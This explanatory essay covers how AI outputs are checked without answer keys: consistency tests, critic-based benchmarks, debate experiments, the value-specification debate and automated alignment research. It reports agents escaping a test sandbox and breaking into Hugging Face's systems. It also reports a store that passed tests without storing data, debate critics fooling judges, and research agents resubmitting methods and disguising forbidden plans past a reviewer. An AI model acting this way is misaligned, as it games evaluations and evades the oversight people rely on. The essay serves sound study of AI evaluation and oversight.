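Researchers tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate, using questions whose outcomes were already known but came after the models' training data ended. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and a forecaster that always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Across about a dozen forecasters, the average betting profit over ten kinds of consistency check had a correlation of 0.62 with the Brier score on the website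 questions and 0.49 on the news questions, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. An alternative measure based on statistical sampling correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66.

The best single check was on conditional probabilities, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 for the betting measure. The simple check on an event and its opposite was unreliable, with a correlation of 0.60 on the website questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where the more consistent forecasters were, if anything, less accurate.

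Strong models tend to be better at most things, so part of the correlation may have little to do with consistency. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. The betting measure does only slightly better, but it has the advantage of testing the forecasts themselves.

### Why passing proves little

If the rule really applies, a contradiction proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, but not which one. The tester has to be sure that it applies, since two versions of a question may differ in a detail that changes the answer. Fluri and colleagues checked their reworded questions by hand for this reason.

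Passing a consistency check is much weaker evidence than failing one, because wrong answers can agree with one another. A forecaster that gives every event a 50 per cent chance passes the check that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100 per cent, and the check that rewording a question doesn't change the answer. A court program that refuses bail to everyone never treats a defendant with a worse criminal record more leniently. Both are consistent but useless, as is a program that returns zero for the sine of every angle.

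More checks make this kind of success harder, but a system can learn to pass particular checks without becoming more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks itself related questions and adjusts its answers until the bettor can no longer profit. This made it more consistent on the checks it had adjusted for, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other checks or its accuracy. In the 2023 experiments, instructing GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite cut strong failures on that check from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent. Training a system on consistency is therefore risky for the same reason as training it on human approval.

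### An answer that stands until someone refutes it

The lack of answer keys has also begun to affect benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models. Benchmarks need questions that the best models find difficult and answers that people have confirmed, and both are becoming harder to supply. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes dropping the answer key and treating an answer as correct until a critic shows a specific error in it that a judge can check.

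Their protocol has two stages. One model writes a question and its own answer, and all the other models try to find a fault in either. If a single criticism holds up, the question is thrown out. Otherwise another model answers the question, and the model that wrote it must either accept that answer or point to a specific fault. The two may argue for up to five turns each. Uninvolved models then vote on whether the criticism is right. If the vote is not unanimous, people decide.

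The critic must supply a witness, which is evidence of an error that someone can check by looking at only a small part of the answer. Suppose an answer relies on the claim that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n*. The claim holds for *n* = 0 through 39. A critic who writes "*n* = 40" has refuted it, because 40² + 40 + 41 = 1681 = 41². The judge can check this certificate of error with one multiplication, without reading the rest of the argument.

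A critic can also win by showing that the answer leaves out steps a judge would need to check it. Without this rule, a model could protect a wrong answer by making it vague, much as the trained programming model in the 2024 experiment did by writing tangled code.

Marro and colleagues tested the protocol on mathematics with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, and 352 questions across 44 areas. This gave 2,464 pairs of a question and an answering model, of which 1,897 remained after the first stage. A formula much like Elo's turned the wins and losses into ratings, which agreed well with the models' results on ordinary mathematics competitions (rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.85). The models were much better at finding faults than at avoiding them. The researchers used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, as a substitute for an answer key. By its judgments, the eight models answered between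 16 and 99 per cent of questions correctly, but were right about criticisms 88 to 96 per cent of the time.

People had to settle only 44 of about 620 challenges to answers, and the whole project took about 90 hours of human work. The researchers report that the rankings hardly changed when weak models such as GPT-3.5 made the final decisions instead. This is limited evidence that weak models can replace people, because the change could affect only the few challenges that reached the final stage.

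Some wrong answers survived. GPT-5.4 compared 3,779 pairs of surviving answers, each pair from two models answering the same question, and found that 160 pairs contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. Nearly all the contradictions involved weak models, and pairs of the strongest models contradicted each other in at most 0.4 per cent of cases. That is encouraging, but two strong models that made the same mistake would not contradict each other.

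The protocol depends on wrong answers having witnesses, as Marro and colleagues acknowledge. They say this condition fails for subjective evaluation and for claims that something exists when nobody has constructed an example. One such claim is that some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians believe it is false, but no single number can refute it, because a critic who shows that 1,000,000 is the sum of two primes has only ruled out 1,000,000. The researchers leave open whether the method can work for ethical reasoning, creative writing and policy analysis, and warn against extending it to areas without witnesses. Even where witnesses exist, a better critic may later refute an answer that has survived.

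### Debates before a weaker judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a more ambitious use of criticism, as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their judges. Two equally capable systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Experiments have supported this only in some settings.

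In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on ten subjects that few of them knew well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange, and chose again. The researchers first gave about half of the participants a mistaken general belief about the subject. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued in three turns of up to 100 words each. Some people instead questioned a single copy that argued for either the true or the false statement. AI judges went through the same procedure, and the table includes some of them, from runs in which they were given no initial belief.

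| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | yes |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | no |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | no |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes |

Debate improved people's accuracy, but they started below the 50 per cent they would have got by guessing. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, and at that size their 57.6 per cent after debate is only about one and a half standard errors above guessing. When the researchers pooled individual verdicts in small groups and gave more weight to confident voters, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, which is firmer evidence. Confidence after the debate was also informative, since 74 per cent of judges who were at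 least 75 per cent confident were right.

Results for the AI judges ranged from a clear gain to a large loss. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 per cent to about the level of guessing. Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts. In panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. The reverse was true in panels of different models, so a panel of identical judges may be little better than a single judge.

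Two months earlier, Kenton and colleagues had reported better results from debate during training. In an experiment on competition mathematics, they added a critic who argued that each solution was wrong. The judge read both sides and voted eight times. The solver's reward was its share of the votes and the critic's was the rest, so the critic gained by exposing false solutions. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy no longer fell after its peak. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for a model trained directly on the correct answers.

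The method worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critic's objections. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and soon won almost every time, even though many of the solutions were correct, because the judge favoured long texts. The researchers capped objections at 150 words, which also prevents an honest critic from fully explaining a complicated error. They think that training through debate will probably end with a critic that fools the judge unless developers restrict the players. They also describe a separate 2026 experiment by Wells and co-authors, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

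Debate can also fail without any training. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, paired five strong models with weaker judges on programming problems and visual puzzles. The judge decided whether the stronger model's answer was right after hearing either that model's defence alone or the defence and a critic. The critic improved the judge's score for recognising right and wrong answers by 7 to 16 points in three pairs, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. One of these judges, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5 per cent of the puzzles itself. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two pairs.

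In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked far less after hearing from a critic, taking the objection on trust and summarising it. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. They also found that a single criticism brought nearly all of the benefit and further rounds added nothing measurable, which fits the simpler protocol of Marro and colleagues.

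Carro and colleagues report that earlier experiments had equally mixed results. In 2022, short debates about a long text did not make judges more accurate. In 2023 and 2024, debates helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, probably in part because the debaters quoted from it. When a 2024 study gave debaters and judges the same information, judges who heard a debate were not consistently better than judges who answered alone.

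### What the judge has to be able to do

Suppose an AI system writes a 300-page opinion on how much tax a company owes, and a person who knows less tax law has to judge it.

A person rating the system's opinion has to recognise whether its conclusion is right in the time available. If training rewarded the system for winning approval, the person also has to avoid being misled by an opinion because it looks right, since the system has learned to produce opinions that do. This takes nearly as much knowledge as writing the opinion.

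A consistency test requires much less of the judge, who only has to know one rule that certainly holds, such as that changing a company's name cannot change its tax, and compare two figures. If the figures differ, the judge knows that something is wrong but not what. The judge learns very little if they agree.

When a critic reviews an opinion, the judge has to confirm a particular fault, such as a building counted twice. This takes some competence, but the judge does not need to understand the whole opinion. The judge does depend on critics to find the fault, and when they find none, the judge cannot tell whether the opinion is sound or was too difficult for them.

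In a debate, the judge has to weigh two opposing cases and check the disputed points, even when one side writes more fluently or at greater length. The judge can do this if the dispute is about a figure in the accounts or the wording of a statute, but may have nothing to check if the two sides disagree about what would be fair.

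## Does output checking answer the worry about human values?

Fairness is one of many things people care about, and the worry about advanced AI is that nobody can write them all down. Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates this with an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until the outcome its user specified occurs. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't take instructions in English, so the user selects her body using a photograph and asks for the greatest possible distance between it and the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air.

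The user could forbid explosions, but then the mother might fall from a window and break her neck. Each added rule prevents one bad outcome but leaves others possible. The user wants her alive, unhurt and not terrified, and would accept some losses, such as the death of the family dog, but not others. Yudkowsky concludes that only a wish containing an entire human morality would be safe. A finite description would cover every judgement a person might make, but he thinks it would be long.

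In May 2024 he added a note because people had misread the essay as arguing that a very capable AI would fail to understand human values. His point was about how much a developer would have to build into the AI's goals, since a system can know what people value without pursuing it.

### From a long description to a small target

The argument that builds on the essay has four steps:

1. A full description of what people value is long and detailed.
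2. If a very capable system pursued a goal that differed from this description in even a few places, the results could be terrible.
3. Training gives a system only limited information about the description.
4. Few of the goals that fit this information match the whole description, so training will probably produce one of the others.

The engineering analogy is an objection to the last step. A long description does not by itself make a goal hard to achieve. Almost no random four-megabyte string is a working flight control program, but Airbus has a program that works. Image generators produce convincing faces, although almost no random arrangement of pixels looks like a face and nobody has written down exactly what a face is.

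A small target is much easier to find when the searcher gets feedback on partial progress. A lock with ten dials of ten digits has ten billion combinations. A thief who learns only whether the whole combination is right needs about five billion attempts on average. If each dial on the same lock clicks at its correct digit, a hundred attempts are enough.

The usual objection to the engineering analogy is that engineers could check their results. They could test the flight program, and the makers of image generators had millions of photographs and could see at a glance when a face was wrong. Defenders of the analogy can reply that people can make AI systems' work checkable too, with certificates, critics and benchmarks. Whether this reply succeeds depends on what those checks establish.

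### An output, a system or an aim

Suppose a city uses an AI system to draw up its bus timetables. A program can check each timetable against written rules, such as a limit on drivers' hours. The check does not depend on who produced the timetable, so even a system with terrible aims could not get one that breaks the rules past a sound checker. This is the strongest argument for checking outputs, and for mathematical proofs such checking may be enough.

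A proof about the system itself would cover every timetable it could produce, much as CompCert's theorem covers every program it compiles, but it would show only that those timetables follow the written rules.

Neither check certifies the system's aims. If a million timetables satisfy the rules, the system's aims determine which one the city gets. The system might pick the one that gets the most people to work on time, or one that strands a poor district on Sunday evenings, if no rule covers Sunday service. The city can add such a rule, just as the user of the Outcome Pump can forbid explosions. But the system's aims would stop mattering only if the rules described everything people wanted from the timetable.

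Checking an output can also miss what a system did to produce it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an attempt to obtain the test's solutions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the scorer worked. In either case, only comparing the agents' final answers with the correct ones could not have revealed the break-in.

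### Conditions that make a passed test informative

Krentsel and colleagues argue that software can pass its evaluation and then fail in use because of two gaps. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and the requirements they wrote down, and the model gap is the difference between the conditions the evaluators assumed and the real ones.

Both gaps appeared when the researchers had an AI system speed up a key-value store, a database that saves values and returns them on request. The new version was six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it did not store the values. The benchmark's values followed a predictable pattern, so the program regenerated them instead. This would not work for real users, whose values would not follow a pattern. A human engineer would probably have rejected such a program immediately, but the researchers admit they had not thought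 to write down the requirement that the store keep whatever its users put in.

They argue that nobody can certify either gap closed in an open, changing world, even with a formal proof. In narrow cases people can close both. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, for example, must output the remainder when the sum is divided by 256, and there are only 65,536 pairs of inputs to check. This requirement covers only the arithmetic, not the circuit's speed or temperature.

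Most software falls between these extremes, and Krentsel and colleagues list four conditions that make the gaps more tractable. Matrix arithmetic meets three of them, as Fountoulakis and colleagues argue, but human values do much worse:

| Condition | Matrix arithmetic | Human values |
|---|---|---|
| An authoritative document fixes what people want | Error bounds set the largest permitted error | Constitutions and declarations of rights exist, but people dispute what they require |
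| A stable formal interface limits what matters in the world | Floating-point standards define the arithmetic | Almost anything can matter |
| An existing implementation shows the right behaviour | Standard libraries such as LAPACK | People themselves, in familiar situations |
| Data are enough to learn a faithful model of the world | Not part of the argument | Partly, for common situations |

Values come closest to meeting the third condition. Developers can compare an AI system with a careful nurse or an honest accountant, whose conduct most people accept. But Krentsel and colleagues warn that such a comparison covers only the cases somebody tries, and that the reference may itself have faults. People do have faults, and there is no human reference for tasks that no person can do. The worry is mostly about systems that do such tasks.

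The fourth condition concerns models of the physical world, such as those trained on video for robots. The counterpart for values would be a learned model of people's judgements. Krentsel and colleagues object that past judgements do not determine future ones. Suppose a shop has approved thousands of refunds of less than $100. The rules "approve every refund with a receipt" and "approve refunds with a receipt up to $1,000" both fit this record, but they give different results for a $4,000 refund with a receipt. The manager may not have an opinion about such a refund until a customer requests one.

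### Do language models already know what people value?

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models had gone a long way towards supplying such a learned model. In his view, GPT-4 could judge whether an action was good about as sensibly as most people, and anyone could read its answers. Developers could therefore use a model's judgement as the evaluation that the Outcome Pump's user could not write. A current language model would not count an exploding building as a rescue, even though nobody gave it a list of bad outcomes that includes explosions.

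Barnett claimed that an evaluation of outcomes now exists in a form developers can use. Instead of having to get an AI system to care about something as complex as human values, they would have the easier problem of getting it to pursue a function they could connect to it directly. He did not claim that Yudkowsky had expected AI to misunderstand values.

Yudkowsky answered that even a perfect evaluator would not change his essay's narrow point, which was about how much has to get inside the AI. He thinks such an evaluator might simplify some approaches, but that they would still be too hard because nobody knows how to make an AI pursue a chosen goal.

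Barnett's argument about specification is the stronger one, at least for the kinds of situations people have often written about. The length of a description of human values matters less if a system can learn most of it from text. But a good judge of ordinary cases may be a poor source of rewards, as the experiments on approval training showed. A system that learned from a language model's moral judgements could drift towards the cases that the model judges wrongly.

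### Disagreement, late harms and search

Even a perfect model of each person's judgement would leave the problem that people disagree. Suppose three residents rank three uses for an empty site in their town:

- Ana: park, school, housing
- Ben: school, housing, park
- Cleo: housing, park, school

Suppose a town must choose between a park, a school and housing. Ana and Cleo prefer the park to the school, Ana and Ben prefer the school to housing, and Ben and Cleo prefer housing to the park. Whatever the town builds, two of the three residents would prefer the same alternative. A checker that rejected any plan a majority wanted to replace would therefore reject all three, however accurate its information about the residents' preferences.

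Someone has to choose a procedure for settling such cases, and different procedures can give different results. Krentsel and colleagues argue similarly that in software, AI agents can find conflicts between requirements, but only people with the authority to do so can resolve them. Companies usually have such people, but no one has that authority for humanity as a whole.

Some harms also appear too late for a checker to catch them. Asbestos was a cheap and effective fireproofing material, but the cancers it causes typically appear decades after exposure. A chess engine's developers learn within hours whether a change has made it weaker, while a learner whose mistakes took thirty years to show up would get one correction in that time. Evaluators can look for early signs instead, but then someone has to know which signs predict the harm, and training would reward the learner for good signs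 even if the harm followed.

A capable learner can also search for flaws in the checker. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one bad output in 10,000. A learner that submits 50,000 bad outputs has a better than 99 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted, if the checker's errors are independent. Feedback makes the search faster, because every error message and benchmark score reveals more about what the evaluator rewards. *Building to the Test* (2026), which tested coding agents on a software library for user interfaces, warns that if an agent can call its checker while it works, a passing score does not mean that the agent built what people asked for.

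Krentsel and colleagues recommend withholding some tests from developers and agents until the final evaluation, a step that would have exposed the contest entries whose code had been fitted to the test generator. They are less hopeful about adding AI reviewers, because reviewers working from the same incomplete requirements may miss the same omissions.

Another advantage of proof checkers over checkers for values is that their flaws can be easier to recognize. When AI models found flaws in Lean's kernel, nobody could dispute that something was wrong, because Lean had accepted a contradiction. If a checker for values had a flaw, the only sign might be an answer that everyone liked, so people might not notice the flaw.

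### Is judging easier than producing?

Many researchers who hope to supervise AI by checking its work rely on the idea that work is easier to judge than to produce. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* extends the idea from puzzles such as Sudoku to Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, although anyone can quickly see whether it works. Alignment researcher Jan Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* applies the same idea to AI critics. People are bad at finding bugs in a large program, but they can much more easily confirm a possible bug that a second model points out.

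The Instagram example is weaker than the Sudoku one because a visitor can see that the photographs load, but not whether the site leaks private messages. Krentsel and colleagues give a similar answer to the general view. They argue that mathematics is a rare field in which nothing relevant lies outside the formal system, and that in other fields any evaluator faces both gaps.

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, has defended the claim that in everyday cases checking something is easier than making it. For example, it is easier to see that somebody has made a tall pile of sand than to make one, and if a pile is too close to the required height to call, the judge can ask for a taller one. He accepts that a refrigerator may have flaws its buyer can't see, but thinks this is a problem for the claim only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than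 noticing them.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued that verification is not easier than generation in general. Anyone can write a program that stops, such as one that just prints a word, but no method can tell for every program whether it will stop. Christiano would let the judge refuse unclear cases here too, such as a program that stops only if ordinary arithmetic contains a contradiction, and ask for another program.

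Wentworth also argued that people without expertise do not know which questions to ask. They can request qualities that are easy to see, but these don't include everything that matters.

A judge who rejects every unclear answer resembles a sound but incomplete checker. This works only if bad answers look unclear, but training a system on approval can teach it to make them look right. Christiano's claim may well be true of most work people do for one another, but the safety of a much more capable system depends on the judge catching the rare dangerous output, even when training has favoured outputs the judge approves.

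In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky rejects output checking for the most important uses of AI. He argues that a very capable system's outputs take effect through the whole world, and that people cannot tell by inspecting them whether the effects will be good. In his view, if people could foresee everything a plan would do, the system that wrote it would be too weak to solve the problems that matter most. The argument doesn't hold for every output, since people can confirm proofs they could not have found. It is much more convincing for a plan that works through markets and governments, because nobody knows what a certificate for such a plan would contain.

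The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a middle position on whether AI systems could safely do alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. In a 2025 essay he sorts this research by how people can judge it. Research that tries to raise a score on an agreed measure is easy to judge. Ordinary experimental science is harder, but scientists have long practice at it and can repeat one another's experiments. Conceptual research, such as an argument that a training method will stay safe in far more capable systems, is the hardest because people have little to go on except the argument. Carlsmith hopes AI systems can do much of the experimental work first and that its results will help people judge the conceptual work.

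### Ten faults that researchers could score

Anthropic has tested AI agents on the kind of alignment research that is easiest to judge. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten known faults of language models, including deception, inventing claims that a source doesn't support, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train it out of a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. It could keep trying for up to two days.

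Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and a method's score on each was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, a method that raised good behaviour from 60 to 80 per cent of cases scored 50 per cent. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any score is zero, so an agent could not succeed by fixing one benchmark and ignoring the rest. In a separate test with a single benchmark, the improvements did not carry over to other measures.

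The agents never saw the benchmarks' test questions, and the operating system blocked their access to the data for an additional, hidden benchmark. The researchers also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities. For every fault, the leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods did better in almost all of the audits with Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour and scores the result.

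Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on each one, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

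In another experiment, a weaker model helped train a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score in the audits to 65 per cent, while the released model scored 72 per cent. The researchers rejected any method that made the model more likely to recognise an evaluation, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could otherwise have scored well.

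These results are good evidence that developers can score some alignment problems and that AI agents can make useful progress against those scores. They do not show that the faults are gone. In the sycophancy runs that tested which parts of the system mattered, the complete system closed only 23 to 29 per cent of the gap. The scores also measure only behaviour, so they cannot establish the aims behind it.

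The agents sometimes cheated as well. After the runs, a monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods they had tried, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score through random variation. In others, an agent had built training data to imitate a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automatic reviewer. None of the flagged methods became a reported result.

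The true rate of cheating may be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 both ran the agents and confirmed the cheating, and it might miss tricks it would use itself. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A system that pursued its score more aggressively could tamper with the scoring or choose only its luckiest runs.

Their results apply to faults that public benchmarks or automated audits can already measure. More serious faults may appear only when a model works alone for days, so each experiment would take far longer than half an hour. The researchers fear that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability. Other faults have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure, so the agents would have no score to raise.
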